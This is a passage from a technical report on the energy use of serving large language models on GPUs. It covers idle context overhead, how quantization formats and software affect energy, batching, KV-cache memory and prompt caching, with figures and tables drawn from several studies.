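Lei and colleagues measured this idle time in practice by recording the power and activity of 756 GPUs in a university cluster every second for 31 days. They counted a GPU as "execution-idle" if it had a program loaded but its computing, memory and communication activity stayed near zero for at least five seconds. In jobs of two hours or more, GPUs spent just under 20% of their loaded time in this state, and it accounted for 10.7% of their energy.

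| Type of job | Share of loaded time | Share of energy |
|---|---|---|
| Serving live requests | 61% | 48% |
| Training | 13% | 6% |
| Processing fixed sets of inputs | 12% | 7% |

The idle power of an L40S agrees well with Vadari's measurements. The GPU drew about 110 W while a program was loaded and waiting, and about 35 W after the program ended. In a separate test, power was still elevated after 2,048 seconds of waiting.

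University workloads may not resemble commercial ones, so the team also replayed five request patterns from OpenAI, Qwen and Azure services. Idle time accounted for 7–65% of GPU energy. The share was highest for a coding service with long gaps between its short requests. The team ran all these tests on the L40S, which had the largest overhead of Vadari's four GPUs, and included gaps shorter than five seconds, so the range may not apply elsewhere.

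Unloading the model would not remove most of these pauses. Half of those recorded in the cluster lasted nine seconds or less, and reloading even a small model takes 30 seconds. Many followed data transfers between the GPU and the rest of the server, which suggests that programs were waiting for data. Faster data loading could shorten those pauses, but saving power between requests requires a method that keeps the model loaded.

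### Lowering idle power without unloading

Nvidia added a driver setting for this in November 2025. According to Nvidia's *580 release feedback & discussion*, setting the environment variable CUDA_DISABLE_PERF_BOOST to 1 stops the driver from automatically moving the GPU to a higher power state when CUDA programs run. The setting works only on Linux and may increase response times in some situations, according to Nvidia's *CUDA Environment Variables*.

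Vadari found that it removed 95–100% of the overhead. On the H100, idle power with a context open fell from 128.1 W to 73.2 W, about the same as with no context. The first request after a minute of idling took 147 milliseconds longer than the following ones on the H100 and 220 milliseconds longer on an A100, but response times were back to normal by the second request. The processor clock still reached full speed under load, and one test with 64 simultaneous requests showed no loss of throughput.

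Lei and colleagues instead used a program that lowered the clocks after three seconds of inactivity and restored them when work resumed. On the coding service's traffic, lowering only the processor clock cut average power by 22% but raised the 95th-percentile response time by 29%. Lowering both clocks cut average power by 34% but raised that response time by 160%. Vadari's results look much better, but those tests used steady streams of requests and single requests after a pause. An operator with bursty traffic should test the setting on that traffic.

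The setting must be in place before the program opens its context. With it in place, unloading the model saves almost no energy unless the operator can switch the GPU off or give it to another job.

It could also help servers that prepare for cold starts in advance. Kim and colleagues cut cold starts to 11–21 seconds by sharing compiled kernels between servers and keeping a process ready on each GPU. That process holds an open context but no model. They did not measure power, but going by Vadari's results, an H100 waiting in this way would draw about as much as one with a model loaded.

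Vadari estimates that the overhead wastes about 460 GWh a year worldwide, with a range of 92 to 1,766 GWh. The central estimate assumes 3.76 million GPUs that are idle 35% of the time and each draw an extra 40 W while idle. It also assumes that every idle GPU has an open context, so the true figure would be lower if many do not.

### When smaller models do save idle energy

Several small models can share a GPU. Four models with 8 billion weights each fill 64 GB at 16 bits, which leaves little room for KV caches on an 80 GB H100. At 4 bits they fill 16 GB. Four separate H100s, each holding one idle model, draw about 487 W. One H100 holding all four would draw about 122 W if several contexts draw no more than one, which Vadari did not test. If the other three GPUs stay on but empty, they draw another 215 W, and sharing saves about 150 W. Switching them off raises the saving to about 365 W.

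*Energy-Aware Scheduling for Serverless LLM Serving on Shared GPUs* (2026) describes Festina, a system that moves work from several models onto fewer GPUs. It used up to 56% less energy than existing systems and met its response-time targets almost as often. Festina also adjusts the GPU resources each request gets, so sharing accounts for only part of that saving.

Concentrating work on a few GPUs slows responses when many requests arrive together. Lei and colleagues directed most of the traffic for an eight-GPU service to a few of its GPUs and lowered the clock speeds of the rest. Total GPU energy fell to 56% of its previous level, but the 95th-percentile response time rose by 80% with four busy GPUs and by 93% with two.

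Fitting a large model on fewer GPUs can save idle energy. When Vadari split a model across two and four H100s in several ways, each GPU's context added 51–54 W. Storing each weight of a 70-billion-weight model in 4 bits lets the model fit on one H100 instead of two. This saves about 50 W if the second GPU stays on and empty, and about 122 W if the operator switches it off.

A smaller model may also fit on a GPU that draws less power. *WattGPU* (2026) reports that an A30, a data-centre card with 24 GB of memory, drew up to 43% less power than an H100 when running Llama 3.1 8B under light load. But a GPU with less memory does not always draw less power. With a context open and the default driver settings, Vadari's 48 GB L40S drew 103 W at idle, while the 80 GB A100 drew 80 W.

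## Serving a quantized model: when fewer bits use less energy

The number of bits per weight has no measurable effect on an idle GPU's power, but it can affect energy use once requests arrive, because the GPU has to read the weights for every token it generates. In tests of single requests with general-purpose software, quantized models nearly always used more energy than 16-bit ones, up to 16 times as much. On busy servers, 8-bit formats that the GPU can calculate with directly reduced energy use by about a quarter.

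### Weights, activations and the KV cache

Weight-only quantization compresses the weights and leaves the activations at 16 bits. The GPU converts the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying, so it does the same arithmetic at the same speed. Memory traffic depends on the software. A fused kernel converts the weights inside the chip and multiplies them immediately, so an 8-bit weight takes one byte of traffic instead of two. Without a fused kernel, one kernel reads the compressed weight and writes a 16-bit copy to memory, and another reads the copy back. That takes five bytes for an 8-bit weight and 4.5 for a 4-bit one, more than twice the traffic of an uncompressed weight, unless the copy fits in the chip's cache.

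Quantizing both weights and activations lets the GPU multiply them directly in 8 or 4 bits. An H100 does 8-bit multiplication at twice its 16-bit rate. But activations differ for every request, so the GPU has to find their range, then scale and round them before each multiplication, and rescale the result afterwards. These steps add small kernels unless the software fuses them with others.

KV-cache quantization compresses the stored keys and values. At each step, the GPU compresses the new token's entries and converts the older ones back. This extra work reduces the memory traffic from the cache, but that traffic may already be small. In Llama 3 8B, each token adds 131 KB to a 16-bit cache, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens has a cache of 131 MB, less than 1% of the 16 GB of weights. For 64 users with 8,000 tokens each, the caches would take up 67 GB, and compressing them could save much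 more traffic.

### Why halving the bytes does not halve the energy

Reading the weights takes most of the time in small-batch decode, so in theory halving their size should halve both the time and the energy per token. *The 1/W Law* (2026) calculates that for a 70-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, going from 16 to 8 bits cuts the time to read the weights from 6.72 to 3.36 milliseconds, which roughly doubles the tokens per joule.

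This assumes that nearly all the energy depends on the size of the weights. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), an H100 running the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 8B at 16 bits used 4.70 J per output token at a batch size of 1. At the rates Vartziotis and colleagues use, reading the weights accounts for about 1.5 J, and the GPU's idle power during that time adds 0.6 J. Halving both would save about 1.05 J, or 22% of the measured total. At a batch size of 64, the same model used only 0.10 J per token, so single-user results are a poor guide to the energy a busy server uses per token.

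A short delay can use up the energy that quantization saves. Reading 8-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones saves 0.75 J per decode step, which an H100 idling at 120 W uses in 6.25 milliseconds. Llama 3.1 8B has 224 large weight matrices, seven in each of its 32 layers, so the saving is gone if conversion lengthens the step by 28 microseconds per matrix. Launching a kernel typically takes several microseconds, so a few extra kernels per matrix can cancel the saving.

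### Single requests on data-centre GPUs

Two studies measured quantized models with Transformers, a widely used general-purpose library from Hugging Face. Delavande and colleagues tested seven models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights on an H100, using prompts averaging about 1,200 tokens and short answers. In prefill, formats shorter than 32 bits cut the larger models' GPU energy by up to a factor of four. These formats can use the GPU's fast matrix units, which have up to 15 times the throughput.

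The gains disappeared in decode. The 16-bit and 4-bit models used about as much energy per token as the 32-bit ones, although the 16-bit models moved half as many bytes. The 8-bit models often used two to three times as much energy as the 32-bit ones.

Delavande and colleagues explain that the GPU spends much of each decode step waiting for the CPU to launch the next kernel, and draws about 120 W while it waits. Reading the weights faster only lengthens the wait. The 8-bit method, from the Bitsandbytes library, also adds work. It picks out activations with unusually large values, multiplies those in 16 bits and the rest in 8, and adds the results.

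They also argue that 4-bit weights do not reduce memory traffic in proportion to their size because GPUs fetch memory in blocks of 32 to 64 bytes. This is less convincing, because a 32-byte block holds 64 such weights and a well-written kernel would use all of them.

Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues had six models with 6.7 to 70 billion weights repair faulty Java programs on a GH200, one request at a time. They tried 13 configurations, eight that compress the weights and five that compress the KV cache. For every model, all 13 configurations took longer and used more energy than the 16-bit original. Peak memory fell by up to 85%, while energy rose by 14% to 1,524%.

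The results for Llama 3 8B on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs, show how much the methods differ. The first column gives the quantization software and the number of bits. Average power is approximate because the study reports medians.

| Version | Peak memory | Time | Energy | Average power | Bugs repaired, out of 525 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 16.5 GB | 14.6 s | 3,509 J | 241 W | 61 |
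| Quanto, 4-bit | −59% | +31% | +34% | 246 W | 58 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | −60% | +52% | +47% | 233 W | 58 |
| Bitsandbytes, 4-bit | −60% | +140% | +139% | 241 W | 49 |
| AQLM, 2-bit | −69% | +73% | +129% | 320 W | 34 |
| Quanto, 8-bit | −40% | +49% | +149% | 405 W | 60 |
| HQQ, 8-bit | −2% | +187% | +542% | 539 W | 59 |
| HQQ, 4-bit | −24% | +198% | +552% | 528 W | 48 |
| HQQ, 8-bit KV cache only | −2% | +28% | +35% | 256 W | 60 |

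The software mattered more than the number of bits. Across all six models and both sets of bugs, 4-bit weights raised energy by 14–167% with Quanto and by 490–1,102% with HQQ. The 8-bit HQQ version of Llama 3 8B had 41% smaller weights, but its peak memory was only 2% lower. HQQ probably writes large temporary copies of the weights, which would also explain why power more than doubled, since copying would keep the memory system busy when the GPU would otherwise be waiting.

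On these short prompts, compressing the KV cache usually cut peak memory by less than 5%, and by 16% at most, but raised energy use by 22–287%.

The two studies got different results for 4-bit Bitsandbytes weights. Delavande and colleagues found that decoding with them used about as much energy as decoding with uncompressed weights, while Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues measured energy increases of 126–352%. Neither paper explains the difference. Software versions, default settings and the speed of the server's CPU, which launches the kernels, could all contribute.

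### How a 32-bit baseline flatters quantization

The same library can also produce large savings. In *Towards Green AI*, Basta (2026) tested ten weight-only methods on five models with 1 to 14 billion weights, using four types of Nvidia GPU. The best were two 8-bit methods, EETQ and Bitsandbytes, which used as little as a quarter of the baseline's energy on tasks with one-token answers. The savings were much smaller on tasks with long answers, such as writing code.

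Basta also varied the lengths of the prompt and the answer. With a 1,000-token prompt and a one-token answer, an A6000 running Llama 2 7B used 3.6 times as much energy without quantization as with 8-bit Bitsandbytes. At a batch size of 8, it used 6.2 times as much. Quantization began to save energy at prompts of about 100 tokens on the A6000 and about 5,000 tokens on an A100.

Smaller weights should save the most energy in decode, where reading the weights takes most of the time, but Basta found the largest savings in prefill, where arithmetic takes most of the time. The likely reason is that Basta used a 32-bit model as the baseline, to keep the effects of 16-bit rounding out of the comparison, and did not test a 16-bit version. But operators normally serve models at 16 bits, and Delavande and colleagues found that switching from 32 to 16 bits can by itself cut prefill energy by up to a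 factor of four. If 16 bits cuts energy by a factor of 4 and an 8-bit method cuts it by a factor of 3.6, both relative to 32 bits, the 8-bit model uses 11% more energy than the 16-bit one.

Results for the weaker methods, HQQ and Quanto, also suggest that the energy savings come from faster arithmetic and not from smaller weights. Both methods rely on PyTorch's ordinary multiplication, and they cut memory use by a factor of 2.5 to 4. As prompts grew longer, their energy use approached that of the 32-bit model but did not fall below it. When the model wrote 1,000 tokens from a one-token prompt, their 4-bit versions used about four times as much energy as the baseline, or more.

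### A small computer that comes close to the ideal

For *Sustainable LLM Inference for Edge AI* (2025), Husom, Goknil and colleagues ran 28 versions of four small models on a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer with 4 GB of memory. They used Ollama, which uses weight-only quantization. They measured power with a precise meter between the board and its power supply, and subtracted the board's idle power of 2.85 W.

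Going from 16 to 8 bits cut the energy per response by 52% for Llama 3.2 1B and by 54% for Qwen 2.5 0.5B. The model files were 47% smaller, so the saving was about what the ideal calculation predicts. The Llama result is stronger evidence, because the 8-bit version used about half the energy even though its answers were 14% longer on average. The 8-bit Qwen generated 20% less text than the 16-bit version, which accounts for some of its saving.

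The Raspberry Pi ran the models on its CPU, so it had no separate GPU to sit idle while waiting for kernels. Its memory is also much slower than a data-centre GPU's, so reading the weights probably took so long that converting them added little time.

Even here, going below 8 bits did not reduce the average energy per response. Llama used 76 J per response at 8 bits, an average of 84 J across the four 4-bit versions and 101 J across the three 3-bit ones. The study's largest saving, 79% per token, comes from a 3-bit version that generated an average of 75 tokens per response, compared with 18 for the 16-bit model. Longer responses spread the energy used to process the prompt over more tokens, so the saving per response was smaller.

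### Formats the GPU can calculate with directly

An H100 can multiply numbers in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs can also use 4-bit formats (FP4). *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured a Blackwell GPU performing 1,926 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 3,851 trillion in FP8 and 7,700 trillion in FP4. Any FP4 conversion happens inside the matrix units, so it needs no separate kernel.

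Higher arithmetic rates help only if the GPU has enough arithmetic to do. Chung and colleagues compared FP8 and 16-bit versions of the same models at equal batch sizes, using vLLM, which is much better optimized for serving than Transformers:

| Batch size | FP8 used less energy | Median change in energy | FP8 was faster | Median change in time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0 of 7 tests | +30% | 1 of 7 tests | +7% |
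| 17–64 | 6 of 13 | +1% | 11 of 13 | −12% |
| 65–256 | 11 of 12 | −11% | 11 of 12 | −11% |

With small batches, scaling and rounding the activations uses more energy than the faster multiplication saves. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) adds that keeping the hardware fully busy becomes harder as precision falls. Software can also prevent energy savings on large batches. The FP8 version of Qwen 3 Coder 480B used more energy than the 16-bit version at every batch size, because vLLM could not yet split the attention calculations across GPUs in the most efficient way, and some GPUs had to wait for others to finish.

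The savings were larger on fully loaded servers. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, ran models on vLLM with a constant queue of requests and left out the start and end of each run, when the server was less busy. They compared FP8 and 16-bit versions released by the models' developers. FP8 used less energy in 27 of the 28 comparisons, with an average saving of 27%. The saving was 31% on an RTX PRO 6000, 21% on a server with eight H100s and 16% on an RTX 5090. The median score on seven tests fell by 0.15 points, too little to distinguish from no change.

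These savings may be larger than those of Chung and colleagues because Yang and Armour did not fix the batch size. Smaller weights leave more room for KV caches, so the server can process more requests in each batch. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) found a similar saving of roughly 30% per token for the 405-billion-weight Llama 3 under three kinds of load.

FP4 could save more energy but lose more accuracy. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tested NVFP4, Nvidia's version, in which each block of 16 numbers shares a scaling factor. NVFP4 used 41% less energy than 16-bit weights and raised throughput by 58%. It also outperformed weight-only 4-bit quantization in speed, memory and energy, though weight-only quantization generally preserved quality better. With NVFP4, scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, fell by 2.2% for Qwen3 8B and 4.1% for Gemma 3 12B.

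### Comparing like with like

The studies' results look contradictory until the baseline and the load stand next to them:

| Study | Hardware and software | Baseline | Load | Energy, as a multiple of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delavande and colleagues | H100, Transformers | 32-bit | One request, decode only | Often 2–3 (8-bit) |
| Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues | GH200, Transformers | 16-bit | One request | 1.14–16 |
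| Basta | Four GPU types, Transformers | 32-bit | Long prompt, one-token answer | As little as 0.25, or lower in larger batches |
| Husom and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 4, Ollama | 16-bit | One request | 0.46–0.48 (8-bit) |
| Chung and colleagues | H100 and B200, vLLM | 16-bit | Batches of 8–16 | 1.13–1.56 (FP8) |
| Chung and colleagues | H100 and B200, vLLM | 16-bit | Batches of 65–256 | 0.71–1.00 (FP8) |
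| Yang and Armour | Three GPU set-ups, vLLM | 16-bit | Always a queue | 0.73 on average (FP8) |

For a busy server, the evidence favours an FP8 version from the model's developer, if the GPU supports the format. In nearly all the server measurements with large batches, quantized models used less energy than their 16-bit baselines. The clearest exception, Qwen 3 Coder 480B, was due to a limitation in vLLM at the time. If batches rarely exceed 16, the 16-bit version may use less energy, so an operator should measure both.

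The evidence is thinnest for a single user with a good GPU and well-optimized software. In principle, weight-only quantization should save the most energy here, since the GPU spends most of its time reading weights and a fused kernel would halve or quarter that traffic. The Transformers results don't rule this out, because they reflect a lack of efficient kernels or a CPU that can't launch them fast enough. A short test will show whether quantization saves energy on a particular machine, as long as it compares the quantized model with a 16-bit one and uses prompts and answers of realistic length.

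### Can running time stand in for energy?

Timing a run is easier than metering its energy use, and some of the evidence suggests that timing is good enough for estimating it. Basta found correlations of 0.989 to 1.000 between running time and energy across the quantization methods. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues found a rank correlation above 0.95 between time and energy for every model.

Running time and energy are highly correlated partly because the running times vary so widely. If one method takes ten times as long as another, it will almost certainly use more energy, and a few such cases can produce a correlation near 1. Someone choosing a method is more likely to be comparing two with similar running times, where differences in power matter more.

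For Llama 3 8B on Defects4J, running time was a poor guide to energy use. AWQ at 4 bits took 52% longer than the original model and used 47% more energy, while Quanto at 8 bits took 49% longer and used 149% more. Bitsandbytes at 4 bits was much slower than 8-bit Quanto but used slightly less energy. Running time was the poorest guide for 8-bit HQQ, which drew more than twice the original model's power.

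A faster format can use more energy. At batch sizes of 17 to 64, FP8 was faster in 11 of the 13 tests by Chung and colleagues but used less energy in only six.

Running time is an even less reliable guide to energy use when the hardware changes. Yang and Armour found that the GB10, a low-power desktop chip, took much longer than an RTX PRO 6000 to run the same models but used 53–62% as much GPU energy.

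*Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) found that power changed little between 16-bit numbers and FP8. A GPU of the H100's generation drew 57.6 W with 16-bit numbers and 57.7 W with FP8, and a Blackwell GPU drew 47.8 W and 45.1 W. But the test used a small model that barely loaded either GPU, so the results are weak evidence about a busy server.

Timing can therefore rule out very slow methods. Choosing between the rest requires a power measurement, and a single average-power reading for each is often enough.

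### Energy per solved task

Quantization can change the quality and length of a model's answers, so energy per token may not reflect the cost of getting the job done. A more useful measure divides the energy of all attempts, including the failures, by the number of successes:

energy per solved task = energy per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

On Defects4J, Quanto's 4-bit version of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B used 79% more energy per problem than the original but repaired 82 bugs instead of 43. It therefore used about 6% less energy per repair (1.79 × 43 ÷ 82 = 0.94). This figure is approximate because the 79% compares median energy per problem, and calculating energy per repair requires the mean. The researchers also ran each configuration only once, so some of the difference in repairs could be due to chance.

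Of the 156 combinations of model, configuration and set of bugs, this was the only one in which energy per repair fell. On HumanEval-Java, an easier set, the same 4-bit model repaired 107 bugs instead of 90 but used 52% more energy, or about 28% more per repair. Quanto's 4-bit version of Llama 3 70B used more than twice the energy of the original and repaired no bugs.

A quantized model can solve about as many problems as the original but not the same ones. The 4-bit Quanto version of Llama 3 8B repaired 58 bugs on Defects4J and the original repaired 61, but only 29 were the same. An operator who switched to the quantized version would lose about half of the repairs that used to work.

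On the Raspberry Pi, lower accuracy cancelled the benefit of 3-bit weights. Dividing the energy per response for Llama 3.2 1B by its average accuracy on the five tests gives a rough energy per correct answer:

| Weights | Energy per response | Average accuracy | Energy per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 159 J | 29% | 550 J |
| 8-bit | 76 J | 35% | 217 J |
| 4-bit, average of four versions | 84 J | 36% | 236 J |
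| 3-bit, average of three versions | 101 J | 18% | 551 J |

The 3-bit versions used 37% less energy per response than the 16-bit model but about the same amount per correct answer. The rise in accuracy from 16 to 8 bits comes mostly from the programming test and may not carry over to other tasks.

Many users quantize so that they can fit a larger model into the same memory. *Bench360* (Stuhlmann, Fadel Argerich and Fürst, 2025) compared 16-bit models with larger quantized models from the same family, running on vLLM with a 24 GB memory limit. The larger model used more energy per token in every test, but it can still use less per correct answer if it is much more accurate. When writing database queries, the 16-bit Mistral 7B was correct 33.5% of the time at 2.78 J per token, while a 4-bit Mistral model with 24 billion weights was correct 52.8% of the time at 3.02 J. If their answers were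 equally long, the larger model used about 31% less energy per correct query. Under the same assumption, the 4-bit Qwen 2.5 model with 32 billion weights used 2.4 times as much energy per correct query as the 16-bit 7B, although it was correct more often (68.1% compared with 56.5%).

The choice of model can matter far more than the number format. Among models that scored above 80% on AIME, a mathematics competition, Yang and Armour measured between 1.5 and 50 Wh of GPU energy per correct answer, depending on the model and the hardware. An operator can get both savings by choosing an efficient model and running it in FP8, which barely changed the scores.

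## Batching requests and using freed memory

Batch size can change energy per token far more than the number format does. One server used about a thirtieth as much energy per token when it was busy as when it handled requests one at a time. GPU memory limits the batch size, so quantization can save energy by freeing memory for larger batches, if enough requests arrive to fill them.

### One reading of the weights for many users

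In each decode step, the sequences in a batch share one reading of the weights, but each needs its own KV cache and arithmetic. With B sequences,

energy per token = (energy per reading of the weights ÷ B) + energy per sequence

When Llama 3.1 8B runs at 16 bits on an H100, reading the weights once takes 2.07 J at the rates used earlier, including the GPU's idle draw during the read. Each sequence with 4,096 tokens of context adds about 0.08 J, nearly all of it for reading 0.54 GB of cache.

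| Batch size | Share of the weights | Cache and arithmetic | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 J | 0.08 J | 2.15 J |
| 8 | 0.26 J | 0.08 J | 0.34 J |
| 32 | 0.06 J | 0.08 J | 0.14 J |
| 64 | 0.03 J | 0.08 J | 0.11 J |

Increasing the batch from 1 to 32 sequences cuts energy per token by 93%. Doubling it to 64 saves only another 0.03 J per token, because the caches then account for most of the energy. With longer contexts, the gains shrink at smaller batch sizes.

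Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured the effect on a whole server. They sent chat prompts at different rates to Qwen3.8 27B, a 27-billion-weight model running on two RTX PRO 6000 GPUs:

| Requests per second | GPU power | Tokens per second | Server energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 662 W | 401 | 2.96 J |
| 2 | 756 W | 595 | 2.13 J |
| 4 | 792 W | 1,158 | 1.15 J |
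| 8 | 800 W | 1,449 | 0.94 J |
| 16 | 802 W | 1,494 | 0.92 J |

Throughput nearly quadrupled while GPU power rose by 21%. The server probably could not keep up at the highest request rate. It produced about 93 tokens for each arriving request, compared with 401 at one request per second, so many requests must have been waiting in a queue. Four requests per second already gave most of the energy saving.

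The same server used 29.8 J per token when it solved mathematics problems one at a time, 32 times as much as at its busiest. With a single coding agent, it used 58.4 J per token, 63 times as much as at its busiest. The agent's context grew with every turn, and the GPUs were idle while it ran tests and other commands.

A desktop computer can use less energy per token than such a server when it serves a single user. In *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, Adolf (2026) calculates from Apple's measurements that a Mac Studio with an M5 Ultra chip uses at most about 15 J per token on a Qwen 3.8 model of the same size. That is half what the server uses per token when it handles one request at a time, but 16 times what it uses when busy.

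Batching saves much less energy when prompts are long and answers are short, because prefill already keeps the arithmetic units busy. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared batch sizes of 1 and 16 for ten-token answers. The larger batch cut energy per token by a factor of 6.31 with 512 tokens of context, but by a factor of only 1.17 with about 4,000.

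Their results also show why a low energy per token can be misleading. When Llama 3.2 1B answered a batch of 16 prompts of about 4,000 tokens each on an H200, 10-token answers took 1,190 J in total and 512-token answers took 5,930 J. Each request used five times as much energy with the longer answers, but energy per output token fell from 7.46 J to 0.72 J because the energy of prefill was spread over more tokens.

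The batch size at which savings level off varies between studies. In *Quantifying the Energy Consumption and Carbon Emissions of LLM Inference via Simulations*, Özcan, Wiesner and colleagues (2025) found diminishing returns above a batch-size limit of 16 for Llama 3 8B, but they estimated power from a formula they had not checked against a meter. *TokenPowerBench* measured a further fall in energy use of about 25% between batch sizes of 32 and 256 for a 70-billion-weight model. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches also make each user wait longer between tokens.

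### Continuous batching

A simple server collects a batch of requests and finishes all of them before it starts the next batch. Suppose each batch has four places, and the answers are 50, 100, 150 and 300 tokens long. The server takes 300 steps to produce 600 tokens, so on average only two of the four places are in use.

Continuous batching refills each place as soon as it becomes free:

1. New requests join a queue. The server checks for a free place in the batch and enough free memory for the request's KV cache.
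2. The GPU runs prefill on the prompt and stores its keys and values. It often splits a long prompt into chunks so that other users' answers can continue in the meantime.
3. The request joins the decode batch. In each step, the GPU multiplies the weights by the newest token of every sequence together, then compares each token with the earlier ones in its own sequence's cache.
4. When an answer ends, the server frees its cache and admits the next request, without waiting for the other answers to finish.

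A steady queue keeps the batch full. When the queue runs out, the longest answers continue in smaller and smaller batches. Yang and Armour found that late tokens in long outputs used 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy, probably because the batches were smaller and the caches were longer.

Batching can also waste energy on padding when prompts differ in length. If a 200-token prompt and a 4,000-token prompt share a padded batch, the GPU processes 8,000 tokens, of which 3,800 are padding. Delavande and colleagues measured this effect without continuous batching, using Llama 3.1 8B and prompts of 200 to 4,000 tokens. Total energy per input token, excluding padding, was lowest at a batch size of 2 and almost 25% higher at 16.

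They also report that energy per output token kept falling as the batch grew. The two results are hard to reconcile because a fixed set of requests should have a fixed ratio of input to output tokens. Perhaps the answers were longer in the larger batches. Either way, grouping prompts of similar length reduces padding, and servers with continuous batching can avoid most of it.

### Evenly spaced requests

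Delavande and colleagues then sent 10,000 requests to Text Generation Inference (TGI), a server from Hugging Face that uses continuous batching. They compared it with the Transformers library handling one request at a time:

| Model and set-up | Energy per request |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, one at a time | 0.12 Wh |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TGI, random gaps | 0.0096 Wh |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TGI, one request every 500 milliseconds | 0.0011 Wh |
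| Llama 3.1 70B, TGI, four H100s | As low as 0.024 Wh |

The first drop, a factor of 12.5, is only partly due to batching. TGI also uses fused kernels, and a change of number format may have contributed, because the paper describes the model that handled requests one at a time as 16-bit in one place and 32-bit in another.

As the section on measurement showed, an idle H100 would use far more than 0.0011 Wh between requests, so this figure cannot be the full energy of a request. It is also only enough energy to read the weights fewer than three times, while answers typically had 10 to 300 tokens. At about 5 milliseconds per step, even a 300-token answer lasts only 1.5 seconds, so about three requests would overlap, which is too few for batching to explain a further ninefold saving.

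Operators could rarely use this method with live users anyway, because they cannot choose when people send requests. They control the timing of background jobs, such as summarising a collection of documents, but submitting all those requests at once should save more energy than spacing them out, because a full queue produces larger batches.

### How many more requests fit

*HBF Sucks?* (2026), a study of memory for language-model servers, gives the size of a sequence's KV cache as

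2 × tokens × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The factor of 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value, and heads are the parallel parts of the attention step. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 8 key-value heads each, and every key or value in a head has 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, each token takes 131,072 bytes. The 70-billion-weight version has 80 layers with the same number and size of key-value heads, so each token takes 327,680 bytes. A 4,096-token sequence therefore needs 0.54 GB with the smaller model and 1.34 GB with the larger one.

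The next table shows how many such sequences fit if the server leaves 10% of GPU memory free for other data:

| Model and GPUs | With 16-bit weights | With 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, one 24 GB GPU | 10 | 32 |
| 8B, one 80 GB GPU | 104 | 126 |
| 70B, one 80 GB GPU | Model does not fit | 27 |
| 70B, two 80 GB GPUs | 2 | 81 |
| 70B, four 80 GB GPUs | 110 | 188 |

On an 80 GB GPU, the 8B model can fit only 21% more sequences with 4-bit weights, because its 16-bit weights took up just a fifth of the memory. The 70B model's 16-bit weights nearly fill two GPUs, so shrinking them frees almost all the space that the caches can use. The exact gain depends on how much memory is held back. With none held back, the two GPUs would fit 14 sequences with 16-bit weights and 93 with 4-bit weights.

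### Turning extra room into an energy saving

The same method as before gives a rough estimate of the saving. For the 70B model on two H100s, reading the 16-bit weights once takes about 18 J, and a batch of two uses 9.3 J per token. With 4-bit weights, the same batch uses 2.5 J per token. Filling all 81 places in the batch lowers the energy per token to 0.3 J.

For the 8B model on one H100, increasing the batch from 104 to 126 sequences saves only about 0.004 J of the 0.1 J used per token. These estimates leave out the energy used to convert 4-bit weights, which can exceed the saving if the software is inefficient.

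The extra places save energy only if requests fill them. The average number of requests in progress equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time each request takes. If an answer takes 20 seconds, filling 81 places needs about four requests per second. If one request arrives every 10 seconds, the server handles two at a time on average, and the other 79 places save no energy.

Extra memory is most useful for long answers. Chung and colleagues ran Qwen 3 32B on one B200 with two kinds of task:

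| | Conversation | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 627 tokens | 7,035 tokens |
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 |
| Energy per token at a batch size of 128 | 0.209 J | 0.312 J |
| Energy per token at the largest batch | 0.151 J | 0.312 J |
| Energy per answer | 95 J | 2,192 J |

The memory held a quarter as many sequences when the answers were longer. The longer answers' caches also raised energy per token at the same batch size, so freeing memory would close only part of the gap.

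Some models gain more from larger batches than others. DeepSeek R1 was still becoming more efficient at the largest batch that fit on eight B200s, so more memory would probably have lowered its energy per token further. Qwen 3 Coder 30B was already close to its maximum efficiency at a batch size of 512.

A response-time target can also keep the batch small. With a limit of 50 milliseconds per token, Qwen 3 30B A3B Thinking ran at a batch size of 64 on one B200 and 128 on two H100s. The older H100s used 53% less energy per token, even though the B200 has more memory than the two combined.

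### Using memory to avoid computation

Many requests begin with the same text, such as an operator's standing instructions or a document that several people ask about. Prompt caching keeps the keys and values for that text in memory, so the server can skip most of the prefill when a later request begins with it.

*When Fancy Eviction Fails* (2026) explains that a token's cached keys and values can be reused only if all the text before it is identical, because they depend on that text. Changing a date at the start of a prompt makes the rest of its cache useless, so fixed text should come first.

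*PrefixBench-H100* (2026) tested 40 requests that shared an 8,192-token prompt and were sent one after another. With TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's serving software, caching reduced GPU energy per request by 20%, from 496 J to 399 J. The paper reports a 31% saving with vLLM. It also describes running times as five to six times shorter, but the TensorRT-LLM runs became only 12% shorter, falling from 76 to 67 seconds. The larger figure presumably refers to the wait for the first token. Caching does not shorten decode, which limits the saving.

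Keeping a prompt in memory can reduce the batch size. For Llama 3.1 8B, an 8,192-token prompt takes up 1.07 GB, as much as two of the sequences in the earlier table. On a full H100, batching 102 sequences instead of 104 raises energy per token by about 0.0004 J, which adds 2 J every second at roughly 4,800 tokens per second. If each reuse saves 100 J, keeping the prompt saves energy as long as someone reuses it at least every 50 seconds. On a server with spare memory, keeping the prompt doesn't measurably increase power draw.

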